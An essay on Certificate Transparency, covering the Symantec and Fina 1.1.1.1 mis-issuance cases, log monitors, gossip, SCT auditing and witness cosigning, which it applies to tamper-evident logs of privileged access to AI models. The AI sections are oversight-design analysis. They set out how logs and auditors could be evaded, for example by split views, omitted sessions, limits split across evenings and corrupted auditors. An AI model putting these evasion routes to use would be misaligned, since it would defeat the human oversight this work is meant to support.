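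Since 15 June, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required every CA that Chrome trusts to put each precertificate in at least one recognised log before issuing the certificate. Google had previously only recommended logging, within 24 hours. DigiCert removed its opt-out on 1 June and told customers that Google now required CAs to log final certificates too, but Google still only recommends this. Chrome can still reject a certificate that meets the new rule, because the rule requires only one log while the browser requires SCTs from two operators. The change matters mainly for software that does not require SCTs, which could still accept an unlogged certificate.

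If a CA ignores the new rule, Google can again respond by restricting the CA's certificates in Chrome or removing the CA from Chrome's list. The logs have made this sanction more precise. The cut-offs for Symantec used the issue date in each certificate, which the CA writes and can backdate. Mozilla's list includes one certificate that Symantec had backdated, though without breaking a rule. When Google withdrew default trust from another group of root certificates in 2025, it rejected certificates whose earliest SCT, which gets its time from a log operator, was later than 31 July.

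### Four conditions for effective refusal

The Symantec case suggests four conditions that made refusal work, and it met some of them only in part.

Chrome checks the SCTs automatically every time it opens a secure page, even if the user suspects nothing. Google's decision to drop Symantec, by contrast, required months of human investigation and argument, and 21 months passed between Ayer's post and Chrome 70. The automatic check is fast because it tests only whether log operators have promised to log the certificate, not whether the CA was right to issue it. Companies can switch the check off on computers they manage, and Chrome stops enforcing it if its list of recognised logs is more than 70 days old.

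Symantec had an interest in a low count of bad certificates and in keeping them valid, while Google and Mozilla, whose browsers could refuse the certificates, did not depend on selling them. But the separation between issuer and browser was incomplete, because Google and Apple each ran a subordinate CA under a Symantec root, and Chrome and Firefox exempted both when they dropped Symantec. Google justified the exemption on the grounds that these CAs were independently operated and audited. Mozilla's list partly supports this, since Aetna and UniCredit, the companies in the same programme with overdue audits, had already lost their CAs. Even so, Google was judging a supplier whose root it relied on. Holding the argument on public forums helped, because anyone could see the evidence and object.

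*A few browsers cover most users.* A site owner could have ignored a warning in a minor browser. Chrome's share of internet users is over 65%, according to *Chrome Policy Update 2026* by Certera, a vendor. The figure is rough, but no commercial site would willingly lose even half that many visitors. Mozilla, a smaller browser maker, planned its steps around Google's. When Gerv Markham (2017) consulted Mozilla's forum about the timetable, he warned that acting earlier than Google would mean "leading on compatibility risk". Mozilla later postponed its last step, while Google went ahead. The drawback is that a few companies hold a great deal of power. Firefox even takes its list of recognised logs from Google's, according to Wilson's *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (2025), although Mozilla can still reject a log itself.

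*Customers can move to another CA.* Google told Symantec's customers that they could get a replacement from any CA that Chrome trusted, and DigiCert reissued several million certificates in the first months after it took over. If sites had had nowhere to go, the refusal would have hurt their owners and visitors more than Symantec, and Google would probably have had to back down. Moving was still hard for some site owners, who needed a particular CA because older devices recognised few others. One commenter who had used StartCom, a cheap CA that Google had dropped earlier, complained that no other CA offered the same kind of certificate and that the alternatives cost at least ten times as much. Google had to allow a long timetable so that Symantec's customers could move.

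None of these sources discusses AI, so applying the conditions to privileged access is an inference. An AI company could build its servers to demand a log entry before each session, but it would be enforcing that rule on itself. Its chief executive can order staff to remove the check unless somebody outside the company is able to stop the computation. That outsider would also have trouble keeping it stopped. A bank can buy a certificate from another CA within minutes, but engineers who depend on an unreleased model can't get it anywhere else. Cutting off the model would stop their legitimate work along with the executive's use of it, which would give the company a strong argument for switching it back on.

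## The unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1 and who notices a bad entry

Even when a certificate passes Chrome's automatic check, somebody has to read its log entry to find out whether the CA should have signed it. In 2024 and 2025, a small Croatian CA put unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1 into the public logs, and about eighteen months passed before anyone reported them publicly.

### Twelve certificates for one address

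The network company Cloudflare runs a free resolver, a service that translates site names into network addresses, at 1.1.1.1. Anyone who can impersonate a resolver can send its users to the wrong machine, as the attacker did to people in Iran in 2011. About 60% of the queries that reach 1.1.1.1 are unencrypted and have no protection against this. Devices that encrypt their queries check the resolver's certificate first. They can't look up the resolver's name before they have a resolver, so its certificate has to contain the numerical address.

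According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina CA issued twelve certificates containing 1.1.1.1 between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina revoked the first after 33 minutes and several others within five minutes, but left one valid for more than three months. Most of the domain names in the certificates, such as test12.hr, did not exist.

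Perincic gave Fina's account in Mozilla's bug tracker, in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*. He wrote that staff had made the certificates to test the live system and had entered 1.1.1.1 by mistake. His count was thirteen because it included one certificate containing 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle. He also wrote that the private keys had never left Fina and that staff had destroyed them.

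Cloudflare could not verify this. To misuse a certificate, an attacker would have needed its private key, control of a user's connection, and a user whose software trusted Fina. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack but could not rule one out. It looked through past routing announcements and found no sign that anyone had diverted its traffic, but this check would have missed an interception close to the user.

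Few people were exposed, because Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not include Fina in their lists of trusted CAs. Microsoft and an EU trust service provider did. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog on certificate security, concluded that the danger was limited to software that relies on the Windows list, such as Microsoft's Edge browser. It counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina unit responsible.

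Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". Major browsers require SCTs, but most software that queries resolvers does not, so the certificates would still have worked in that software if Fina had not logged them. Perincic acknowledged that 33 valid Fina certificates, of a type used for payment services, were in no log. Fina described the publication of the test certificates as a result of its error, but Cloudflare pointed out that Fina had been right to publish them.

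### Eighteen months in public view

Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice, because it operates CT logs and runs a monitor that alerts customers to certificates for their sites. Its report lists three failures. The monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare had not filtered its own alerts well enough, and it orders too many certificates under too many names for its staff to check by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its domains.

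Cloudflare then mishandled outside warnings. Someone raised the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received a report through its vulnerability programme the next day and another early on 3 September, but staff misjudged both. Later that morning the team saw *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a message on Mozilla's public mailing list that listed three certificates that were still valid. Cloudflare declared an incident 69 minutes later. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

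Fina's own controls had missed them too. Its staff regularly checked a sample of issued certificates, but Perincic wrote that "by oversight" the sample did not include test certificates. Fina also had no software to check a certificate's contents before signing. Outside auditors visited every year, and after the incident the Croatian supervisor told Fina to hire one that had never audited it before. Unmitigated Risk described it as more likely that auditors had missed the certificates than that Fina had hidden them.

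### Who reads the logs

Plenty of people read CT logs, but many of them are not looking for bad certificates. Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, in *Uninvited Guests*, ordered 4,657 certificates over ten weeks for new web addresses containing random characters that nobody could guess, so visitors could learn of the addresses only from the logs. The sites received 1.5 million requests from 31,898 internet addresses. By grouping requests for the same files, the researchers identified 105 malicious campaigns, some looking for security holes, that used the logs to find new targets.

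Site owners who watch for false certificates usually use a paid or free monitor, because the logs are too large for most of them to check themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, estimated that the active logs held about 15 terabytes in October 2018 and were growing by 44 gigabytes a day. They searched five monitors for the certificates of the 1,000 most popular sites. Nobody had a complete list for comparison, so they combined the results from all five and counted what each monitor lacked. The best missed 12.6% of the combined total and the worst missed 52.3%. The monitors did much better on less popular sites, where the best missed at most 1%.

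Andrew Ayer, who had exposed the CrossCert certificates in 2017, founded SSLMate, one of the five monitors. He disputed these findings in *Reliability of Monitors*, a thread that Kimura (2023) had opened on Google's CT forum. He wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results, had counted certificates that no browser would accept, and could not name one valid certificate that his service had missed. Ayer was defending his own product, but he offered to publish the emails. The original paper partly supports him, because it attributes many of SSLMate's misses to four very large domains, such as Amazon's hosting service, that SSLMate did not let the researchers search.

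In one of their smaller tests, the researchers ordered 102 certificates for their own test sites, so they knew exactly what a search should return. Four monitors, including Ayer's, found all of them within eight hours. Facebook's monitor had still not returned 21 of them about four weeks later.

Several of the same researchers ran a larger trial, reported in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), that searched six monitors for about 4,000 sites over 52 days in early 2020. They counted a certificate as missed if a monitor failed to return it on any day when it should have. By this measure, the monitors missed between 8.4% and 65.7% of 964,050 certificates, but some of these were only late. The best monitor, crt.sh, eventually returned every certificate, almost always within six days. SSLMate also returned every certificate eventually. Entrust's search page took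 34 days to show 99% of the new certificates it found, and it never returned more than half of the total.

Some of the faults would have helped an attacker. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a site owner who searched for "www.facebook.com" would not have seen a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers treat as the same name. Cloudflare's failure to alert on IP addresses was a similar fault. These trials are old, and some monitors have since fixed faults or closed, but site owners still have little assurance that a search is complete.

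Researchers have proposed several ways to check a monitor. Sun and colleagues built software that compares monitors, and Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, designed an extension that lets a site owner verify the notifications it receives. Treitz describes receipt-based tests that can show when a monitor failed to report a certificate. None of these methods would have solved Cloudflare's other problem, that it had more alerts than its staff could read.

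### Why a site owner can tell

A log operator can't tell a false certificate from a genuine one, but a site's owner can, because it knows which certificates it ordered. Treitz describes the owner as having "access to the ground truth".

The owner also has a reason to look, since an impostor would rob its customers and damage its reputation. It can find the relevant entries by searching for its own name, which an attacker can't leave out of a false certificate.

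People other than the owner can sometimes spot a bad certificate. Zhang suspected the Fina certificates because 1.1.1.1 is well known to belong to Cloudflare, and he thought it highly unlikely that Fina's customer had proved control of it. He could not be certain, but a Cloudflare engineer confirmed that Fina had not had permission.

None of these sources discusses AI, so what follows is an inference from them. A log of privileged access would record what a company's staff did, but a session would rarely be suspicious in itself, because researchers routinely remove safeguards for good reasons. To recognise misuse, a reader would have to know why somebody ran a session and what they did with the results.

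### One entry and six possible readers

Take the chief executive who runs 20,000 agents for an evening, and suppose that the company publishes a little more than a date, a category and a hash. The entry is complete and true:

```
session began     9 March, 19:40
safeguards        off
agents            20,000
user's role       executive
stated purpose    security testing
approvals         1
hash of record    5d0e…c7
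```

The private record adds the executive's name, the transcripts and a fuller purpose, which is to find weaknesses in the computers that a national election authority uses to report results. The authority may have hired the company to do this, or the executive may be collecting weaknesses to use on election night. In both cases the agents search the software for flaws and write code to exploit them, so the transcripts could be identical. The cases differ in whether the authority asked for the test and who received the findings.

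The executive knows which it is, but an honest executive has nothing to report and a plotter will keep quiet. Users can help more when somebody else has used their account, because they know which sessions they started, much as a bank knows which certificates it ordered. If each employee received a private alert for every entry under their account, they would quickly catch a colleague who borrowed their login to hide a session, or an AI agent that used their password without permission. The alerts would have to reach employees by a route that the company's administrators could not block.

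A colleague could recognise a session that makes no sense. The head of security testing, for example, would know that the team had no such project, and might wonder why an executive was doing the work in person. But the colleague would need the user's name and the full purpose, and the public entry has neither. Even with both, the colleague might assume that there was a confidential contract, and would risk a job and perhaps valuable shares by asking. Forethought's warning about fewer human witnesses also applies here, because if AI systems took over the testing, there would be no head of security testing to notice the problem.

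The company's security team could read the whole record, but to recognise a bad entry it would also need the contract with the election authority and a record of where the findings went, which a log of model use does not contain. The team is paid to review the record, but it works for the executive. It could also fail as Cloudflare and Fina did, by receiving more alerts than it can review or by checking a sample of sessions that excludes internal tests.

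A journalist would have a strong motive to investigate but little information. From the public entry alone, they could ask why an executive needed 20,000 agents without safeguards on a weekday evening. The company could answer that it was testing security for a client it can't name, and the journalist couldn't disprove it. The log would help more if an employee leaked the private record with its random number. The journalist could then check the record against the published hash, and the company could no longer dismiss it as a forgery.

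A regulator could demand the record and the contract, then ask the election authority whether it had ordered the test. That would settle the matter if the regulator had the legal power to do so and a reason to choose this entry from thousands. The regulator's motive to look is less certain. An agency that answers to the head of government may not investigate if that person is part of the plan, which is a reason to give legislators from several parties the same access, as Forethought proposes.

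The election authority is in nearly the same position as a site owner. It knows whether it ordered a test, and an attack would harm it. But it has no reason to look at an AI company's log, and it would not find its name there if it did. The company could add a field naming the organisation whose systems the agents are testing and send that organisation an alert. The alert should be private, because attackers would read a public list of systems under test, just as they read new web addresses in the CT logs.

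A log field naming the target would be easier to evade than the name in a certificate. An attacker needs the victim's name in a false certificate, but the agents will work just as well if the executive leaves the field blank or names somebody else. Many uses also have no single target who could say "we did not order this". If the executive had asked for a plan to win over generals, the people harmed would be voters and legislators, and none of them keeps a list of authorised plans to compare it with.

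### Rules that strangers can check

One reply is that readers would not need to know anyone's intentions if the company published rules in advance, stating which roles may use a model without safeguards, which purposes it accepts, how many agents are allowed and which approvals are required. Anyone could then compare each entry with the rules.

The Fina case supports this reply. Within about a day and a half of Zhang's report, a mailing-list participant who signed as Wayne ran one search on Censys and listed seven more faulty certificates. Three contained private network addresses, which any organisation can use internally and which no CA may certify. Another contained bare names with no ending such as .com, and the rest had spaces or underscores in their site names. Wayne did not need to know who had ordered the certificates, because the faults were visible in them.

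Another participant, Watson Ladd, found a certificate that looked "a little suspicious" but broke no rule he could point to. He wished he had a genuine one to compare it with. Most misuse of privileged access would probably look similarly ambiguous to an outsider.

Still, rules would catch some bad entries. If the company allowed at most 5,000 agents without safeguards and required two approvals, the entry for 9 March would break both rules, and a stranger's software could flag it within seconds. The executive would have to work on a smaller scale, persuade a second person to approve, or falsify the entry, and any of these would make a plot harder. Strangers can also do this checking for everyone, whereas a site owner who doesn't watch the certificate logs isn't protected by other owners' monitoring.

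Someone other than the AI company would need to write the rules. Fina published its own rules, which had allowed test certificates on the live system since June 2019. Perincic wrote that staff had followed this procedure, but in those same rules Fina had promised to obey the industry's rules, which made no such exception. The obvious exception for an AI company would be for researchers who test models without safeguards. If its rules exempted "safety evaluation" from the limit on agents, the executive could avoid the limit by choosing that label.

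Someone also has to run the check and act on the result. Wayne's search took little effort, but from the mailing list discussion, no one appears to have run it until the 1.1.1.1 certificates had drawn attention to Fina. Two weeks later, Zhang noted in the bug tracker that Fina had still not revoked the additional certificates, even though they clearly broke the rules.

A plotter who knows the limit can also stay just under it. Someone allowed to run 5,000 agents could run 4,900 on each of four evenings, and every entry would be within the limit. Readers could detect this by adding up a user's sessions, but only if the company gave each user a code name that stayed the same across entries. Outsiders might then identify some users from their working hours, or from activity that stops suddenly when somebody resigns.

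## Gossip, auditing and witnesses against a log that shows different histories

A stranger who checks every entry against the rules, as Wayne did with Fina's certificates, protects other people only if everyone reads the same log. A dishonest operator can show the stranger one list of entries and an attacker's victim another. Google engineers who build logs list four checks in transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*: that an entry is in the log, that the log has only grown, that all readers see the same entries, and that the entries are honest. They warn that people often make one or two of these checks and believe they have verified the log. Inclusion and consistency proofs cannot show that all readers see the same entries.

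### Two histories that both pass

Suppose a dishonest CA has signed a false certificate for a bank, and the operator of a log is helping the attacker. On Monday the log has six entries and everyone holds the same tree head. On Tuesday the operator adds two more, but builds two versions of the tree (the hashes here are made up and shortened):

| | Shown to a customer | Shown to the bank |
|---|---|---|
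| Entries 0 to 5 | the same | the same |
| Entry 6 | false certificate for the bank | a florist's certificate |
| Entry 7 | a school's certificate | a school's certificate |
| Top hash, six entries | 9c41… | 9c41… |
| Top hash, eight entries | e07b… | 52da… |

If the customer's software requests an inclusion proof for the false certificate, the proof passes, because the certificate is entry 6 in that tree. If it requests proof that Tuesday's log extends Monday's, the operator sends H[0–3], H[4–5] and the customer's version of H[6–7], and both top hashes come out right. The bank's monitor downloads its two new entries, which are certificates for a florist and a school, then rebuilds the tree and gets 52da…, matching the top hash the operator gave it. Its consistency proof also passes, using the other version of H[6–7], so the monitor finds nothing to report.

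Neither reader notices, because neither has received the other's tree head. The operator has to keep the deception going, because every later tree head covers entry 6. If a tree head from the customer's version ever reaches the bank, the bank will hold two contradictory statements, both signed by the operator. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) describes such a pair as strong evidence that anyone who receives it can check.

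The evidence is weaker if the two tree heads are for logs of different sizes. The bank can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator can't supply, but the bank would have no signed record of the refusal. A monitor with a full copy of the log has stronger evidence, because it can hash the first eight entries and show that the result differs from the top hash the operator signed for the eight-entry log.

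The operator must recognise each reader to keep showing it the same version of the log. Treitz and Robert Künnemann point out in their 2026 paper that a monitor downloads every entry, whereas a browser would ask about one certificate. Monitors could make themselves harder to recognise by also requesting individual inclusion proofs, but existing ones don't.

### A promise that the operator never keeps

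On today's web, an attacker can avoid having to show different histories. Browsers never ask for an inclusion proof, so the log operator can sign an SCT and never log the certificate, which researchers call omission. The log has only one history, so every reader gets the same tree heads and comparing them reveals nothing. Only someone who holds the SCT can prove that the operator broke its promise to log the certificate, and the SCT usually comes inside the false certificate, which the attacker shows only to the victims.

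Because browsers require SCTs from two operators, both must cheat for an attack to succeed. Treitz and Künnemann count seven operators whose logs Chrome and Firefox accept, and eight whose logs Safari accepts. Since the attacker can choose which two to use, the rule protects users only if no two operators are willing to collude.

### Gossip

Laurie, Langley and Kasper wanted readers to exchange tree heads but left the method for later. An IETF working group took it up in 2015. The last version of its proposal, *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), describes three channels.

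One gossip method sends SCTs back to the site they came with. Suppose a bank's customer in a café receives a false certificate for the bank's site. The browser stores the certificate and its SCTs, and sends them to the bank when it next reaches the real site, perhaps from home. The bank now has a certificate it never ordered and can pass it to auditors. It learns nothing new about the customer, since it already knows who visits its site. Browsers send the same data several times because the interception should eventually end, though that could take a long time for someone whose whole country's network is hostile.

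In a second channel, websites act as pools for tree heads. At each site, a browser leaves the tree heads it has seen and picks up those that other browsers have left. This is safe for privacy only if many people hold the same tree head, because a log operator could give one person a unique tree head and use it to track them from site to site. Browsers would therefore exchange only recent tree heads, and none from logs that issue them too often. Finally, a browser could send everything to one auditor that its user trusts.

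No browser adopted the scheme. In *Gossiping in CT*, his slides for the IETF's hundredth meeting, Nordberg reported that he knew of no browser implementation and of two auditors that used parts of the draft. The draft expired in July 2018, and the IETF has since closed the working group.

Privacy was one obstacle. In the IETF's *AD Review*, an area director pointed out that a browser might collect an SCT in one place and automatically return it from another, revealing to the site that the same person had been in both. The next version of the draft forbade returning SCTs in the background. Each such fix gave browser makers another rule to follow. Websites would also have had to install software to store and forward what browsers sent them, mainly to benefit the system as a whole. Sending tree heads directly between browsers was no easier, because browsers have no standard way to contact each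 other and many are behind home routers that block incoming connections.

*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed that routers, rather than browsers, do the work of gossip by collecting the tree heads that cross the network unencrypted. A log operator who couldn't tell which routers were collecting would have to show all of them the same history. The scheme depends on browsers fetching tree heads. Two Chrome engineers, writing as rsleevi and eranm (2015), designed a way for Chrome to fetch them and request inclusion proofs over DNS. Chrome does not request such proofs today.

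### How Chrome samples

Chrome sends a sample of certificates and their SCTs to Google, which looks them up in its own copies of the logs. According to *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020), Chrome doesn't ask a log operator for an inclusion proof because the request would reveal which site the user was visiting. The first users to take part had agreed to share browsing data for security purposes. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) dates the start of this auditing to March 2021. With the auditing in place, Google later dropped its rule that one SCT must come from a Google log.

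DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to extend SCT auditing to everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites. These users had not volunteered, so Chrome sends less data about them. It picks one SCT at random from the certificate and skips it if it is on a built-in list of 1,024 popular ones. Otherwise it sends Google only part of the SCT's hash, and Google returns the logged SCTs that match that part. Chrome sends a full report only if the SCT it picked is missing from the answer, and at most three times in the life of the browser. Chrome sends nothing for users who turn Safe Browsing off, as DeBlasio confirmed in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*.

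Chrome's sampling rate for SCT auditing is one in 10,000, according to Chris Thompson of the Chrome team in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, a thread begun by Lehmkuhl (2024). Thompson added that most users would make few audits or none. Chrome decides at random whether to audit a certificate when it first encounters it and remembers the decision until the browser restarts, so visiting the same site every day hardly raises the odds of an audit.

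If each victim's browser checks the false certificate with probability *p*, and *n* browsers receive it, the chance that at least one of them checks it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The result depends heavily on the number of victims:

| Sampling rate | 1 victim | 100 victims | 10,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 (Chrome) | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

At Chrome's rate, an attack would have to reach almost 7,000 victims to have an even chance of being detected. An attack as large as the one on Iranian Gmail users, which involved nearly 300,000 addresses, would produce about 30 checks. An attack on one dissident would almost certainly go unnoticed.

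The formula also assumes that the attacker can't influence *p*, but Stark and Thompson list ways he can. He might watch people's traffic first and avoid attacking those who send reports, or block the reports for as long as the victim stays on his network. Their first version sent each report only once and left retries for later.

DeBlasio wrote in Lehmkuhl's thread that the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for catching faults. It had recently detected that a log called Sabre 2025h1 failed to add certificates within its merge delay. Detecting a targeted attack would require a sampling rate several orders of magnitude higher. Lehmkuhl had found that even at the existing rate, the auditor protected privacy less than Google had thought, because most visits go to a small number of popular sites and Google could often narrow a query down to about two candidates.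 DeBlasio conceded the oversight but considered the privacy loss small. Lehmkuhl suggested using cryptography that hides the query from the server, and raising the sampling rate for popular sites, which receive about 95% of visits.

### Who can be blamed

Treitz and Künnemann compared these defences formally using Tamarin, a program that either proves a property of a protocol or finds an attack on it. The attacker in their model can read, block, replay and forge any message on the network, and can take over CAs, log operators and monitors, but can't break the cryptography.

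They asked whether the participants could afterwards name everyone who had caused a browser to accept a false certificate, without naming anyone innocent. They called this accountability, and it is more demanding than identifying just one culprit. They started with plain certificates and a trusted outsider who checks each one, for instance by telephoning the site's owner. They then replaced the outsider with logs and monitors, and added first auditing, then gossip.

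| System | Whom one must trust to identify a guilty CA | Can it identify an operator who hides an entry? |
|---|---|---|
| CT alone | the monitor and the log operators | no |
| CT with gossip | the monitor and the log operators | yes, with a trusted monitor |
| CT with SCT auditing | the monitor | yes, with a trusted monitor |
| SCT auditing with signed receipts | none of the three parties | yes |

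Without extra defences, a dishonest log operator can hide the false certificate from an honest monitor, so the monitor has nobody to blame. Auditing removes the need to trust the operator, because the monitor gets the certificate from the browser. If the monitor knows which certificates the bank ordered, it can blame the CA, and if the certificate is missing from the log, it can blame the operator as well.

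Gossip can expose a dishonest log operator without showing whether a CA did anything wrong. A browser that has checked an inclusion proof sends its tree head to a monitor. The operator gives the monitor a different history, which does not extend that tree head. The monitor detects the contradiction and correctly attributes it to the operator. But it has received only a hash, so it can't tell whether the hidden certificate was false or legitimate. A malicious operator could even cause such an alarm over a harmless certificate.

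Treitz and Künnemann conclude that the data a protocol makes public determines who can be held accountable. A full certificate carries the CA's signature and can be used to prove misconduct by the CA. An SCT carries the log operator's signature and can be used to prove that the operator omitted the entry. A tree head carries only the operator's signature and can be used to prove that the operator showed two histories.

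These results hold only for certificates that someone audits, which at Chrome's rate is very few. The auditor must also be honest and know the truth about each site. Chrome's auditor is Google, which also makes the browser, runs logs and largely decides which logs count. The receipts in the last row would let a site's owner show that a monitor had seen a false certificate and ignored it, but they are a sketch that nobody has deployed. The model also assumes that hash trees work perfectly and leaves out certificate revocation.

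Readers must have a secure connection to the log. Otherwise, an attacker could replay an old message from an honest operator to make an entry appear to be missing, and a badly designed check could wrongly blame the operator.

### Witnesses

Gossip and auditing detect a deception after somebody has accepted it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), by Syta and colleagues, proposes preventing it by having a group of independent witnesses sign each statement together with the authority that issued it. Syta and colleagues built this into Google's log software as a test. The log server attached the witnesses' collective signature to each tree head in a field that older software ignores. A browser could then check the signature, an inclusion proof and the certificate without contacting anyone. This would work even if the user's internet provider was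 helping the attacker and blocking every honest log.

For each log, a witness stores the size and top hash of the last tree head it signed. When the operator sends a new tree head, the witness checks the operator's signature and a consistency proof from the old tree head to the new one. If both are valid, the witness signs the new tree head and stores it in place of the old one. A witness that has already signed the bank's version of the log above will refuse to sign the customer's version, because no consistency proof can connect the two.

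A witness doesn't read a log's entries, so the same witness can serve almost any log, whether it lists certificates or software, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* notes. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that gossip between browsers is hard to build and does not scale. It proposes witnesses that need little storage or computing power and don't need to contact each other.

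The current specifications take the same approach. Under *tlog witness*, only the log operator, and sometimes a monitor, contacts the witnesses, so readers do not have to. Under *tlog cosignature*, a reader should check that enough witnesses have signed a tree head before trusting an inclusion proof, and the reader decides how many are enough.

How many dishonest witnesses does a split view need? Say there are *N* witnesses, *f* of them dishonest, and readers accept a tree head with *k* signatures. The operator needs *k* signatures on each of the two versions. An honest witness signs only one version, while a dishonest one will sign both:

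```
signatures the operator needs:      2k
signatures the operator can get:    (N − f) + 2f = N + f
a split view is possible only if:   2k ≤ N + f
```

To get two conflicting versions of the log signed, the operator needs at least 2*k* − *N* dishonest witnesses, where *N* is the number of witnesses and *k* is the number of signatures readers require. With ten witnesses and five required signatures, it needs none, because it can show one version to five honest witnesses and the other version to the rest. If readers require eight signatures, it needs six dishonest witnesses, but three offline witnesses can then stop the log.

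Witnesses also leave a gap that requiring more signatures cannot close. Sigsum (2021), a project that builds logs for signed checksums, describes an operator who keeps sending a monitor the same old tree head, so the monitor believes that nothing new has arrived. Meanwhile the operator adds a false entry, the witnesses correctly sign the larger tree, and the victim accepts it. Nobody has signed anything contradictory, so the signatures cannot prove misconduct afterwards. Sigsum therefore puts a timestamp on each tree head and has witnesses roughly check it, so that a monitor will notice if its latest tree head is stale.

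### Who runs witnesses in 2026

Google's TrustFabric team, which also maintains Google's CT logs, built the first sizeable witness network. Its OmniWitness software signed tree heads for logs of Go software, Android and computer firmware, among others. To make witnesses easier to run, the team designed a small dedicated device, the ArmoredWitness, and placed 15 with trusted people around the world. transparency.dev counts all 15 as one "reputational unit" because one team at Google operates them. In the calculation above, they should count as one witness, or perhaps slightly more because the custodians hold the hardware.

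Independent organisations have begun to run witnesses, though mostly for testing. In April 2026 Google listed a development witness that nobody should rely on "for any reason" and a staging witness for final testing, and was still preparing one for production. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a service that has decent odds of bugs and whose monitoring does not page staff. IPng Networks, which also operates CT logs, runs a staging witness and a testing witness that it promises to support until December 2029. IPng uses Google's OmniWitness software, so a single flaw could affect both organisations' witnesses. Browsers still trust the log operators and have no witness signatures to check if two operators collude.

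### Three or four auditors for an AI company

None of these sources discusses logs of privileged access to AI models, so the following is an inference. Such a log would have few readers. OpenAI, for example, has agreed to work with four outside evaluators. This would make gossip easy. Four auditors could email each other their tree heads every evening without revealing anything private, because everyone already knows that they read the log.

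Split views would matter if the company's servers refused to start a session without an inclusion proof. An executive who wanted to hide an evening's work could have the operator give the servers a history that contains the session and give the auditors one that doesn't. The company could also show one history to legislators of the governing party and another to the opposition. If the servers and the legislators insisted on the auditors' signatures, the company would need accomplices among the auditors:

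| Auditors | Signatures required | Dishonest auditors needed for a split view | Absent auditors who can stop the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The log needs at least four auditors so that one corrupt auditor can neither help the company show two histories nor stop the log by refusing to sign. With four auditors, readers must require three signatures. Two corrupt auditors could still help the company show two histories, but each of the two honest auditors would see a different one. If the auditors also compare tree heads, the honest ones will discover the discrepancy that evening. The company would have to corrupt three auditors to avoid detection.

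These figures assume that the auditors are independent. If two of the four belong to the same parent company or answer to the same government, one instruction can recruit both as accomplices, and the threshold of three fails. Stealing those two auditors' signing keys would have the same effect without their knowledge. An AI company that picks and pays all four auditors may already have enough influence over two of them to defeat the threshold. Fifteen auditors chosen this way could be weaker than four from different countries with different sources of income.

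Unlike a bribe, a court's secrecy order might only forbid an auditor to talk about what it has seen. The auditor could still refuse to sign a second history, and others would notice the missing signature. Ordering the auditor to sign would be much more aggressive, though a government involved in a seizure of power might do it. Requiring all four signatures protects best against forced signing, but it gives any one auditor a veto. If one stopped signing, the company could argue that it must run its models unlogged until that auditor returned.

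Witness signatures don't reveal omissions. If the executive's session never enters any version of the log, all four auditors will sign a consistent history without it. To catch the omission, an auditor must sample jobs from a source other than the log, such as a list of jobs on the company's computers that its administrators can't edit, and request an inclusion proof for each one. If the same executive controls the records from which the auditor draws the sample, the chance of catching the omission is zero however many jobs the auditor checks.

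If the auditor has a real list of jobs and checks a 1% sample, the chance of catching the evening's work depends on how many jobs it is recorded as. If each of the 20,000 agents is a separate job, the auditor should draw about 200 of them and will almost certainly find the gap. If the executive runs all of them as a single job, the chance is 1%, and the chance of catching him at least once over 100 such evenings is 63%. Checking every job would avoid this problem, and inclusion proofs are short enough for software to do it. Chrome samples to protect its users' privacy and limit the load on Google's servers, but a handful of auditors inside one company would have less reason to.

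If four auditors each check a separate random 1% sample, together they have a 3.9% chance of catching one hidden job and a 98% chance of catching at least one of 100. An order that silences three of them reduces these figures to 1% and 63%. A contract that lets the company approve what auditors publish could have the same effect. But one auditor who is free to speak can still expose an omission without signatures from the others.

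Auditors could prove the company at fault with two contradictory tree heads, or with a signed promise to log a session that never appeared in the log. Neither would identify the executive, who could say that an engineer made a mistake. To identify him, the record would need a request, signed with a key that only he holds, that states the model, the safeguards he wanted removed and the number of agents. Whoever approved the session should sign the same request.

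## Merkle Tree Certificates and the issuer that runs its own log

An AI company that logs its own privileged access would build the model, run the log and employ the people whose access is logged. On the web, CT splits the comparable work between a CA, which writes and signs the certificate, and log operators, at least one of them outside the CA's control, which sign and date a receipt for it. In a newer design, Merkle Tree Certificates, the CA runs the log and outsiders' signatures are the check on the CA, which is closer to the AI company's situation.

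### WoSign's false dates

The Chinese CA WoSign showed in 2016 why it helps to have a date set by someone other than the CA. Many older certificates depended on SHA-1, a hash function that was no longer secure. Starting 1 January 2016, industry rules barred CAs from issuing SHA-1 certificates, and Firefox and Chrome rejected any with a start date on or after that day. But the CA writes the start date itself, so WoSign could set it in December 2015 and keep supplying customers whose old equipment couldn't handle SHA-1's replacement.

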